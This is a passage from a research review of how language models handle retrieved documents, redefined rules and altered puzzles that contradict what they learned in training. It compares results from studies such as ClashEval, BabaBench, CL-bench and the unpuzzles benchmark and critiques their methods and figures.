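Wu, Wu and Zou, in *ClashEval* (2024), varied the size of the contradiction. They wrote more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, sports records, recent news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. For doses, records and news figures, they multiplied the true value in the document by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, so a maximum dose of 30 mg could become as little as 3 mg or as much as 300 mg. They moved years by up to a century in either direction. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

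The researchers first asked each model the question without a document, so they could separate cases where the model was right and the document was wrong from cases where the reverse was true.

| Model | Document wrong: keeps own answer (%) | Document wrong: takes document's answer (%) | Document right: keeps own answer (%) | Document right: takes document's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 4.2 | 90.1 |
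| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 5.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 7.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 4.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 5.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 4.1 | 79.3 |

All six models followed correct documents much more often than wrong ones. This does not necessarily mean they can tell true documents from false ones, because the two groups of cases differ in other ways. A model that answered wrongly without the document was probably less sure of its answer, and some of the wrong documents were wildly wrong.

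Models followed the document less often as its value moved further from their own answer, and the models that did best overall had the steepest decline. Models also followed the document less often when they had given their own answer a high probability. The researchers fitted a straight line to this relationship for each type of question, using the models whose probabilities were available, and the slopes ranged from about −0.1 to −0.45. At the steepest slope, a model that gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 follows the document about 27 percentage points less often than one that gives it 0.2, while at the shallowest the difference is about 6 points. Confidence made more difference for dates than for news, perhaps because the models had learned little about recent news and their confidence there meant less.

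The older T5 results fit the same pattern. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a word of the wrong type, such as a person's name, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. On those questions, it was also more likely to adopt a substitute answer that named a famous person than one that named an obscure person.

In June 2024, GPT-4o led Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two responses, but it repeated a document's wrong answer 50% more often than Claude Sonnet. Wu, Wu and Zou conclude that a model that scores high on knowledge benchmarks may not be the best choice for answering from retrieved documents. Their warning is reasonable, but it is based on six models that their developers have since replaced.

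FaithEval, another benchmark from 2024, rewards the opposite behaviour. It has 4,992 question-context pairs, according to *aiXamine* (2025), and in one of its three parts the context contradicts common sense or world knowledge. The model should give the context's answer anyway. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models had particular trouble with this part and often fell back on common knowledge. A model that scored perfectly on that part by always following the context would accept every false document in ClashEval. FaithEval marks a response as correct if it contains the expected answer, so a model could presumably state the context's claim, dispute it and still be marked correct.

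FaithEval's results are also dated, but the difficulty persists. In Zhang and colleagues' tests from October 2026, counterfactual contexts roughly halved Gemma-4-31B-it's accuracy on the same kind of task.

### How firmly the model remembers the fact

A model's confidence in one answer is only a rough guide to how well it knows a fact. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, instead asked each question in seven different wordings and grouped the answers that agreed. Their measure of memory strength is

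*S*(*Q*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*N*<sub>*i*</sub> ÷ 7) log (*N*<sub>*i*</sub> ÷ 7),

where *N*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of answers in group *i*. The score is 0 if all seven answers agree, about −0.41 if one differs from the other six, and about −1.95 if all seven are different. The researchers counted a score of −0.25 or higher as strong memory. Because no score between −0.41 and 0 is possible, this category contains only the questions that a model answered the same way all seven times. (The measure rewards consistency and not truth, so a firmly held error also counts as strong memory.)

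The researchers then showed the model a short statement that contradicted its answer and asked it to choose its own answer, the statement's answer or "Uncertain". All six models kept their own answer more often as memory strength increased. The question set also made a large difference. GPT-4 kept its answer on 13.3% of questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, but on 50.0% of questions from Natural Questions, whose subjects are generally better known.

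This goes against the idea that models readily accept any coherent contradiction. The statements were short, clear and fluent, and GPT-4 still rejected half of them on the better-known subjects. Li and colleagues also compared several ways of strengthening the evidence:

| Evidence for the new answer | GPT-4 keeps its own answer, PopQA (%) | GPT-4 keeps its own answer, Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
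| One sentence | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| The same sentence three times | 2.6 | 17.3 |
| The sentence and two paraphrases | 1.3 | 11.3 |
| Three sentences with added detail | 9.3 | 39.9 |

The last row uses a slightly smaller set of questions, on which GPT-4 kept its answer 12.5% and 48.8% of the time after one plain sentence. Added detail therefore helped much less than rephrasing the same claim. Xie and colleagues had used roughly this kind of longer, more detailed passage, so the detail alone probably does not explain why models followed it so often.

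Memory strength is a poor predictor of how different models respond to a contradiction, though. Claude 3.5 had strong memory on average, but it kept its own answer on only 2.0% of the Natural Questions items and chose "Uncertain" on 41.6%. LLaMA3.2-3B had weak memory on average but kept its own answer on 26.4%, more than any other model except GPT-4. Developers may have trained some models to hedge, which could explain part of the difference.

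### What the model has to do with the passage

In 2026, Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and five smaller open models on several tasks that used the same facts. In the passage-only task, the model had to answer from the passage and ignore what it knew, while in the own-knowledge task it had to ignore the passage. One question asked for the most common occupation in Kodimunai, a village in India. In the researchers' example, the model's own answer is fishing, but the passage says that many residents work in IT, medicine, engineering and similar fields. The model therefore had to choose the IT option in the passage-only task and "fishing" in the own-knowledge task.

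The table gives accuracy when the passage agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it plausibly, or made a far-fetched claim.

| Model | Passage only: agrees | Passage only: plausible | Passage only: far-fetched | Own knowledge: agrees | Own knowledge: plausible | Own knowledge: far-fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
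| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | – | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |

Sun and colleagues show GPT-5.2's passage-only scores only in a plot, but they report that it lost about 31 points on far-fetched passages. They call this the largest loss of the six models, a claim repeated earlier in this report, but their detailed results show larger losses for Qwen2.5-14B (45.8 points) and Qwen2.5-7B (36.2 points). GPT-5.2 does have the largest loss in the own-knowledge task, where a plausible passage lowered its score by 55.5 points.

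Plausibility had a consistent effect only when models had to ignore the passage: all six did better when its claim was far-fetched than when it was plausible. When they had to follow the passage, three of the five open models did worse with far-fetched claims and two did better. OLMo2-13B's passage-only scores mean little, because it got only 25.9% right even when the passage agreed with its memory, which is about the score expected from random guessing among four options.

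In a third task, the models had to copy out the sentence that answered the question, and most did at least as well with contradictory passages as with agreeing ones. Mistral-7B could locate a far-fetched claim much more reliably than it could use one as an answer. Its copying score, which measures overlap with the correct sentence, rose from 76.7 with agreeing passages to 85.2 with far-fetched ones, while its accuracy in the passage-only task fell from 65.3% to 38.2%.

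In another task, closer to what a search assistant does, the model received one passage that agreed with its memory and one that contradicted it, and had to report both answers. When the contradiction was plausible, no open model chose exactly the right pair of answers more than 10.2% of the time. On a score that gives partial credit, GPT-5.2 got 59.7, about the same as Qwen2.5-7B's 60.2, although each model had its own set of questions. Averaged over models, 37.4% of errors gave only the memorised answer and 23.1% gave only the contradictory one. When the contradictory passage appeared several times, these figures changed to 14.6% and 48.1%. This supports Xie and colleagues' finding that models favour the passage that matches their memory, but shows that repetition can outweigh that preference.

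Explaining why the usual view was wrong also had a strong effect. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's passage-only accuracy from 70.2% to 85.5% and lowered its accuracy in the own-knowledge task from 25.7% to 4.1%.

### After the model has given its own answer

Jeripity Venkata's 2026 experiments used a simpler contradiction, a single false sentence followed by the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost always followed the false sentence, but did so less often when the conversation already contained their own answer. He also divided the 450 questions into three equal groups by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Pages in the most obscure group had fewer than 400 views each, and those in the most famous group had about 2,900 or more.

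| Model | Sentence alone (%) | After own answer, obscure subjects (%) | After own answer, famous subjects (%) | Told to use own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

When the conversation contained no earlier answer, a subject's fame made almost no difference to how often Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence. Both did so about 99% of the time even for the most famous subjects. When there was an earlier answer, both models followed the false sentence about 24 percentage points less often for famous subjects than for obscure ones, and often kept to the well-known fact instead.

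How the earlier answer appeared in the prompt also mattered for GPT-5.5 and Claude. When the user's message told them what they had said before, GPT-5.5 still followed the contradiction 98.2% of the time and Claude 94.2%. Both resisted more when the answer appeared as their own previous turn. Jeripity Venkata thinks that telling a model what it said does not create a real commitment, though the added statement that a source disagreed may explain part of the difference. Llama followed the contradiction about equally often in both versions, 70.0% of the time when the user reported its answer and 72.5% when the answer appeared as its own turn.

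Gemini changed its answer almost regardless of the subject's fame or earlier turns. But when told to use its own knowledge, it usually resisted the document, so it seems to follow documents by default, not because it can't recall the fact.

The rates in the last column, 7.6% for Claude and 11.8% for Gemini, appear to leave out many replies. Jeripity Venkata ran this condition on 100 questions, and his breakdown by fame implies that Claude followed the false sentence on only five of them and Gemini on six. Those counts produce the reported rates only if he excluded replies that matched neither the false sentence nor the expected answer, which would be about a third of Claude's replies and half of Gemini's. The models rarely followed the false sentence, but they often said something other than the expected answer.

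Jeripity Venkata cites a finding by Marjanović and colleagues that whether a fact changes over time predicted a model's resistance to contradicting documents better than popularity did. He tried to test this by counting edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, a database of facts, and found no effect once he had accounted for popularity. But his questions were mostly about stable facts such as who directed a film, and an edit to the film's entry may have nothing to do with its director. His results are therefore little evidence of how a model handles a fact that has changed since it was trained, such as who is prime minister.

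The study is a single-author preprint with some careless errors. Its discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for famous subjects after an earlier answer, but that is the rate for obscure subjects. It also cites a supposedly separate study under the catalogue number of Xie and colleagues' paper. Neither mistake affects the measured rates, but the preprint's account of earlier research needs checking against the original papers.

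### Why the figures differ so much

GPT-4 rejected a single contradictory sentence half the time on Natural Questions, while GPT-5.5 almost never did on PopQA. The models are several years apart, but differences in the prompts may also explain the gap. Li and colleagues included the memorised answer among the options they gave GPT-4. Sun and colleagues cite work by Kortukov and colleagues, who found that models are more likely to stick to a wrong answer if it appears anywhere in the context, even as a distraction. An answer in an earlier turn would have a stronger effect of the same kind.

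Some evidence counts against this explanation. Li and colleagues note that when Xie and colleagues compared multiple-choice and free-text answers, GPT-4's agreed 96% of the time. However, models in that study nearly always followed the passage, so the format could make little difference. The format may matter more for the well-remembered facts on which GPT-4 resisted the passage.

The two 2026 studies also seem to disagree about explicit instructions. All five of Jeripity Venkata's models followed the document essentially every time when told to use only that document, but GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points under a similar instruction in the other study. Plausibility probably explains much of the difference. Jeripity Venkata mostly replaced one film director or author with another, while the 31-point loss came from passages that GPT-4o had rewritten to be as implausible as possible. GPT-5.2 also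 had to find the answer in a whole passage and choose among four options, so the contradiction may not have caused the entire loss.

The results differed more when the models were told to use their own knowledge. GPT-5.5 followed the document only 6.1% of the time, whereas GPT-5.2 gave its own answer only 33.7% of the time when the passage was plausible. The quality of the evidence seems to matter more here than the difference between the models. GPT-5.5 was given a bare false sentence and a warning that the document might contain errors, while GPT-5.2 was given a real passage supporting an answer that the original dataset also accepted. Switching to that answer disobeyed the instruction but was often not a factual mistake.

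So the strength of the memory matters most when something in the prompt cues the memorised answer, and a clear instruction can override this effect in either direction. How plausible the document's claim is affects how well the model follows the instruction. These studies support each part of this account separately, but none varied all four factors for the same model and the same facts, so the full account is pieced together from dissimilar experiments.

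Both kinds of mistake matter for assistants that search the web. Wu, Wu and Zou mention Google's AI search summaries, which in 2024 advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the system had retrieved mistaken or satirical pages. The reverse mistake, rejecting a correct document because it contradicts an outdated or wrong memory, was much rarer in ClashEval. When the document was right and the model had been wrong, the six models kept their own answer only 4% to 7% of the time. Kortukov and colleagues likewise found that models correct themselves more reliably with real documents than tests with artificial ones had suggested.

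## When the prompt changes rules or word meanings

A changed rule affects every step that depends on it, whereas a false sentence about a film's director affects one answer. Wu and colleagues tested changed rules, such as the switch to base nine described earlier, in 11 tasks. A model that has learned a general method for addition should do about as well in base nine as in base ten, but one that has mostly learned patterns specific to base ten should do worse.

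### Adding in base nine

The sum 57 + 46 is 103 in base ten but 114 in base nine. In base nine, 7 + 6 is one nine plus four, so the right-hand digit is 4, with 1 to carry. In the next column, 5 + 4 + 1 is one nine plus one, which is written 11. A model that added in base ten would answer 103, and one that used base nine only in the right-hand column would answer 104.

The researchers used 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. For bases other than ten, they left out sums that would have the same answer in base ten. GPT-4, asked to think step by step, got 98.2% right in base ten and 38.6% in base nine. GPT-3.5 fell from 99.0% to 9.8%, and Claude 1.3 from 98.7% to 0.9%. These models all date from early 2023, so the scores don't show how current models perform.

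A low score could mean that the model didn't understand the instruction about the base. To check, the researchers gave the same description of base nine and asked which number comes after a given one. Half of the 200 questions used numbers ending in 8, where the answer depends on the base (in base nine, 20 comes after 18), and half used numbers ending in 0, where the answer is the same in base nine and base ten (21 comes after 20). A model that ignored the instruction would score 50%. Claude scored 47.5% and Google's PaLM-2 scored 53.5%, so their base-nine results are almost no evidence of how well they add.

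GPT-4 scored 90%. If all 20 of its mistakes were failed carries, it handled 80 out of 100 carries correctly. If it were equally reliable when adding, it would get a sum with two carries right about 64% of the time, still far above 38.6%. Misunderstanding the base therefore probably explains only part of GPT-4's drop.

With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base nine rose to 88.4%, which cut the gap with base ten from 59.6 points to 11.5. In base eight, a single example raised accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%. Wu and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained in base nine, where the gains from adding examples were getting smaller. But a few examples closed most of the original gap, which is hard to explain if the model knows only base-ten answers.

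### From chess to melodies

The table shows GPT-4's results on seven of the tasks, again with step-by-step prompting. The last column gives results on the comprehension check for the changed rule.

| Task | Change | Default (%) | Counterfactual (%) | Check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out a Python program's output | Lists start at position 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
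| Locating objects in a room | Compass directions rotated by 90° | 98.0 | 24.0 | 100.0 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Exactly two of the three cards must share a number | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Recalling a note from a famous melody | A different key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |

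The chess score is worse than it looks, because half of the openings were legal and guessing would get 50%. The logic score may overstate models' ability, because Wu and colleagues made the premises false by replacing words, such as "dogs" with "headphones", and a model could swap the words back and solve the original problem. A similar shortcut wouldn't work for list positions, because the change affects lists and dictionaries differently.

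The compass task shows that the default condition is partly a guess about the training data. The researchers treated a vertical axis pointing down the page as normal, as in most image-processing software, but the axis points up in some plotting libraries. PaLM-2 did better with north and south swapped (95%) than in the supposed default (84%), so the "counterfactual" version may not have contradicted what that model had learned.

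### Redefined operators

For *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026), Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues wrote 30 short problems about logic and digital circuits, some of which give a familiar symbol a new meaning. In ordinary Boolean notation, AB means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". One problem defines AB as A + B and asks for the simplest form of AB + A′B. Under the usual meanings, the answer is B. Under the new definition, the expression becomes "(A or B) or (not A or B)", which is always true, so the answer is 1. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered B, while Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the new definition.

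Claude failed a different problem, in which the prompt described a "NAND gate" that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. A standard NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. ChatGPT accepted the prompt's description, but Claude rejected it and used the standard gate. Claude's response is an error if the prompt's definitions override the standard ones, as they would in an exam that redefines its terms, but an engineer who found the same description in a data sheet might reasonably assume it was a misprint.

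These examples are more informative than the percentages. Overall, Claude and ChatGPT each got 90% of the problems right and Gemini got 80%. On the redefinition problems, they scored 85.7%, 85.7% and 71.4%, which would fit seven problems with one, one and two failures. Thota and colleagues report that all three models had their lowest accuracy on these problems, but ChatGPT did slightly worse on ambiguous hardware questions (83.3%), and Claude and Gemini each scored just as low on problems with missing information. The breakdown of errors also covers only a third of Claude's mistakes and two-thirds of ChatGPT's. The test has no matched problems that use the usual definitions, so there is no way to calculate how much redefinition lowers accuracy. It shows that recent models sometimes fall back on the standard meaning of a symbol after reading an explicit redefinition, but it is too small to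 show how often.

### Games that defy common sense

In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, blocks of words on the board spell out the rules, and the player can change the rules by pushing the blocks. For example, WALL IS STOP makes walls solid. If the player breaks up that sentence, the character can walk through walls. If the player forms WALL IS YOU, the player controls the wall. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the game to build BabaBench, which has 45 levels with ordinary rules, 45 with rules that contradict common sense, such as LAVA IS SAFE, and 50 in which the player must change the rules.

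The models played in two ways, by writing out a list of moves and by writing a Python program to solve the level. The table shows the percentage of levels solved on the first two sets.

| Player | Moves, usual rules | Moves, unusual rules | Program, usual rules | Program, unusual rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.9 | 2.2 | 13.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 62.2 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 53.3 | 26.7 |
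| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.8 | 13.3 | 40.0 | 31.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 | 13.3 | 68.9 | 31.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.2 | 13.3 | 71.1 | 31.1 |
| People | 95.6 | 82.2 | – | – |

Every model in the table did better when it wrote a program than when it listed moves, but a gap between ordinary and unusual levels remained. Claude's gap shrank from 44.5 points to 37.8, and Gemini's from 48.9 to 40.0. Llama's grew from 8.9 to 26.7, mainly because it had solved so few ordinary levels by listing moves that its score could not drop much on the unusual ones. When DeepSeek listed moves for the unusual levels, its reasoning averaged 16,000 tokens (words or word fragments), the maximum allowed, so it may have failed some levels because it reached the limit.

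Xu and colleagues also claim that larger models handle such rules worse than smaller ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling. The evidence comes from a separate experiment in which no model played a level. The researchers showed each model a board with a counterintuitive rule and compared the probabilities of two possible next moves:

Δ*P* = *P*(move that follows the rule) − *P*(move that follows common sense).

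A negative Δ*P* means that the model prefers the common-sense move. When the prompt stated the rule in English, Δ*P* fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families: from −0.10 (1 billion parameters) to −0.18 (70 billion) in Llama-3, from 0.16 to −0.11 in Pythia, and from 0.48 to 0.09 in Qwen. When the prompt stated the rules as code, Δ*P* rose with model size in all three families, reaching 0.29 in the largest Llama-3 model.

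These trends are consistent in direction, but it's unclear what they measure. Qwen's smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had by far the highest score in English, yet the much larger Qwen2.5-7B solved only 2.2% of the unusual levels by listing moves. A tiny model that picks the right move so confidently may be reacting to a word in the prompt instead of working out what the rule implies. BabaBench supports inverse scaling in the probabilities of single moves, but not in play. In the one pair of same-family models that played the game, Qwen2.5-72B beat Qwen2.5-7B under both kinds of rules and with both methods.

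The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to write a simulation of each level's rules, which a conventional search program used to find the moves. They trained it on about 600 pairs of examples. Each pair showed the same map under contradictory rules, so the model could not write the right simulation from the map alone. With paired training, the system solved 93.3% of the ordinary levels and 75.6% of the unusual ones, compared with 88.9% and 60.0% after standard fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues take the larger gain on unusual levels as a sign that paired training specifically helps the model override what it has learned to expect. But failures fell by about 40% on both sets, from 5 levels to 3 on the ordinary set and from 18 to 11 on the unusual one, so paired training may simply have made the simulations better.

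### Invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) looked for any success that familiar patterns could not explain. The term "stochastic parrot" describes a language model as a system that strings together likely words without regard to meaning. The researchers described invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model, and a Qwen model with and without step-by-step thinking. They gave no example outputs, so the models had to work from the description.

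One experiment used pairs of letters that rarely occur together in English. The baseline prompt asked for an ordinary English story. A second prompt listed the rare pairs but still asked for an English story. A third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's stories, the median share of rare pairs was 0% in the baseline, 0.2% when the prompt only listed them and 56.6% when it asked for the new language. For Qwen with thinking, the shares were 0%, 2.1% and 62.9%. Simply echoing unusual text from the prompt would not explain these differences, because the second and third prompts contained the same pairs. Llama barely used the pairs at all, and the difference between its results for those two prompts was not statistically significant.

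Other tasks broke the rules of grammar. In one, each sentence needed a second, irrelevant verb ending in "-qw", and every model got at least some of these right. In the hardest translation task, the correct answer had no characters in common with the prompt. Some models still produced exact translations, but others scored no better than random strings. The researchers searched eight large training collections for phrases from their prompts and answers and found no sign that the models had seen the tasks before.

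Zimmerman and colleagues set out to show that models can follow such rules at all, and their evidence for that is good. But it gives little indication of how large a gap to expect, because there is no matched task in ordinary English with a comparable accuracy score, and counting rare letter pairs is a loose measure of whether a story is in the new language. Merely listing the pairs also made every model slightly more likely to use them, which shows that the literal text of the prompt has some influence.

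### New knowledge is a different test

CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) tests whether models can learn from material in the prompt. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 expert-written contexts, such as the legal system of a fictional country, the manual for a new product or a programming language with its own syntax. Of the ten models tested at release, GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The average was 17.2%. All ten models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

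These scores look dreadful next to GPT-4's 38.6% in base nine, but the scoring is much stricter. Each task has a checklist with an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements, and a response counts as a solution only if it meets all of them. If the requirements were independent and equally difficult, a model could meet about 92% of them and still solve only 24% of the tasks. (They are neither, so this is only a rough guide to how much an all-or-nothing score can hide.)

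A failure on CL-bench also does not show that a contradiction caused it. The experts who created the contexts invented material, altered real material, or used specialised and very recent material. The altered material, such as a changed historical event or mathematical definition, is the most likely to contradict what models have learned. But Dou and colleagues do not score it separately, and they have no matched tasks with the original versions. When they tried the tasks without the contexts, the model they used solved less than 1%, so memory rarely supplies the right answer, though it could still lead a model to a wrong one.

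The error analysis also doesn't show whether the failures came from a conflict with what the models had learned, because a model can ignore part of a document for other reasons. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55.3% of its failures and misused something in 61.5%, with many failures in both groups. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery and told the model to call a function that did not exist in the documentation. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, but the alternative it wrote left out a compulsory request for airspace and never specified the drone or its destination. It overlooked parts of a long document, and there is no reason to think that anything it had learned about drones caused this. Models generally solved fewer tasks as the input grew longer.

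A CL-bench score is therefore a useful guide to how well a model works from an unfamiliar manual, but a weak guide to whether it will follow a manual that contradicts standard practice. The same groups at Tencent and Fudan University later released *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and activity logs. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 19.3%. The tasks are different, so the lower score does not mean models have become worse at learning from context.

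### Are unfamiliar rules simply harder?

A model that does worse under unfamiliar rules might do so only because the changed task is harder or because it has had less practice with it. Most people would also add more slowly and make more mistakes in base nine, but that wouldn't show that they had only memorised sums. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes could make the tasks harder. Sums in base nine have more digits on average, and a musician who transposes a melody may first recall each note in the original key and then convert it.

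They reply that people could master the new conditions given enough time, even if they made mistakes at first. That is plausible for addition, but they tested no people. The base-eight results are better evidence that extra difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Adding in base eight is about as hard as adding in base nine, yet without the step-by-step instruction GPT-4 got 82.3% right in base eight and 23.4% in base nine. Programmers use base eight, so it probably appears more often in the training data. This suggests that familiarity causes the gap, which is still compatible with the objection because practice also helps people.

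Results on longer sums are weaker evidence of memorisation. GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base ten and 14.6% in base nine. Wu and colleagues take the much steeper fall in accuracy from two-digit to four-digit sums in base nine as a sign that the model had memorised base-ten answers. But a four-digit sum has twice as many columns as a two-digit one, so a model with a fixed chance of error in each column that got 38.6% of two-digit sums right would get about 15% of four-digit sums right without any memorisation.

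BabaBench also tested people, who first watched a tutorial video. Their solve rate was 13.3 percentage points lower under unusual rules, so the objection is at least partly right. Claude's and Gemini's solve rates fell more than three times as far when they listed moves. However, people's failure rate rose fourfold, from 4.4% to 17.8%, while Claude's doubled, from 42.2% to 86.7%. People therefore coped better than Claude if one compares drops in solve rate, but worse if one compares the ratios of failure rates. The models also had to plan without feedback, whereas the people presumably saw the board change as they played.

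Comprehension checks test only whether a model has understood the change. If GPT-4 can say where the knights and bishops start but cannot judge the openings, it has probably understood the new starting position. It may still lack practice in reasoning from that position, just as a person can understand a new keyboard layout and still type badly on it.

Wrong answers that match the default rule are harder to explain by lack of practice. A model that is merely struggling should make all sorts of mistakes, not the particular one that comes from following the usual rule. When ChatGPT and Gemini simplified the redefined expression to B, they gave the answer that the standard meaning produces. Wu and colleagues saw something similar when they asked GPT-4 to write code for upside-down drawings. As a check, they also asked for a line at the top of the page, which should end up at the bottom. In some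 cases GPT-4 moved the line correctly but left the house or penguin the right way up.

Wu and colleagues found a similar result in a larger analysis. They asked models whether they believed the premises and conclusions of 1,204 logic problems, then checked which problems the models got right. The models did better when the correct verdict on the argument matched their belief about its conclusion, which suggests that they sometimes judged the conclusion and neglected the premises. This shows that prior beliefs affect models' answers, but not that models are unusual in this respect, since people have the same bias.

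None of these studies properly compares a rule that contradicts what the model has learned with one that is equally new but contradicts nothing. Logical operators would make this comparison easy. Thota and colleagues include one problem that defines the symbol ⊗ as OR and another that defines NAND as AND. A few hundred pairs of such problems, differing only in the symbol, would keep the difficulty constant. If models followed the definition when the symbol had no settled meaning but fell back on the standard meaning of NAND, unfamiliarity could not explain the difference.

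## When a familiar problem has been altered

Famous puzzles are useful for detecting recitation because their solutions are all over the internet. If researchers change a condition that the answer depends on and a model still gives the published answer, the error is unlikely to come from lack of practice, especially if the change made the puzzle easier.

### One puzzle in three versions

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

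The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two groups and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two groups either stays the same or changes by three. For every chameleon to become maroon, for example, the purple and yellow groups must both be empty, so the difference between them must be zero. A difference can only reach zero if it starts as a multiple of three, and here the differences are 2, 2 and 4.

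The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon. The correct answer is "yes", and a model that recites the published solution will answer "no".

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, answered "yes" but still used part of the old solution. It calculated a remainder on division by three, found that only an all-maroon island was compatible with it, and concluded that this outcome was possible. But this compatibility shows only that the old proof of impossibility no longer applies to maroon. o1 never described a series of meetings that would produce an all-maroon island, though a test that checks only final answers would still give it full marks.

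The third version has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. This version is as easy to solve as the altered one, but its wording no longer resembles the famous puzzle. A model that solves it but fails the altered chameleon puzzle can evidently do the reasoning that both require.

### How far accuracy falls

Malek and colleagues made trivial versions of 97 well-known puzzles, which they call "unpuzzles". Four people marked the answers and looked for solutions almost identical to the published one. The percentages in the last column are calculated from their counts.

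| Model | Original puzzles (%) | Unpuzzles (%) | Wrong answers on unpuzzles | Wrong answers that nearly copy the old solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 78 | 31 (40%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 70 | 26 (37%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 64 | 25 (39%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 50 | 14 (28%) |
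| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 39 | 22 (56%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 39 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 36 | 20 (56%) |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 25 | – |

The gaps range from 13.4 points for o3 to 61.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. (The text of the paper gives 9.1 and 54, which don't match its own table.)

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, found even larger drops with RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark. They asked 17 people to collect simple problems, mostly brain teasers and children's puzzles, and to write a variant of each that looks almost the same but needs a completely different solution. Variants that changed only the numbers did not count. The benchmark has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs about images.

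In one pair, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after 300 ÷ 130 ≈ 2.3 hours. In the variant, which differs by one Chinese character, they drive away from each other and never meet. o1 failed this variant in English as well, but that is weak evidence because the translated wording, "in the opposite directions", is also true of cars approaching each other.

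Accuracy on the text problems fell by 52 points on average across 23 models, two of which also ran in a reasoning mode. o1 went from 86.1% to 29.9% and DeepSeek-R1 from 86.5% to 22.7%. Models that did better on the originals also tended to do better on the variants, with a correlation of about 0.72. The drop is larger than it would be for a random selection of puzzles, because Yan and colleagues picked originals that leading models could already solve and set no such condition for the variants. That could hardly account for a drop of 52 points.

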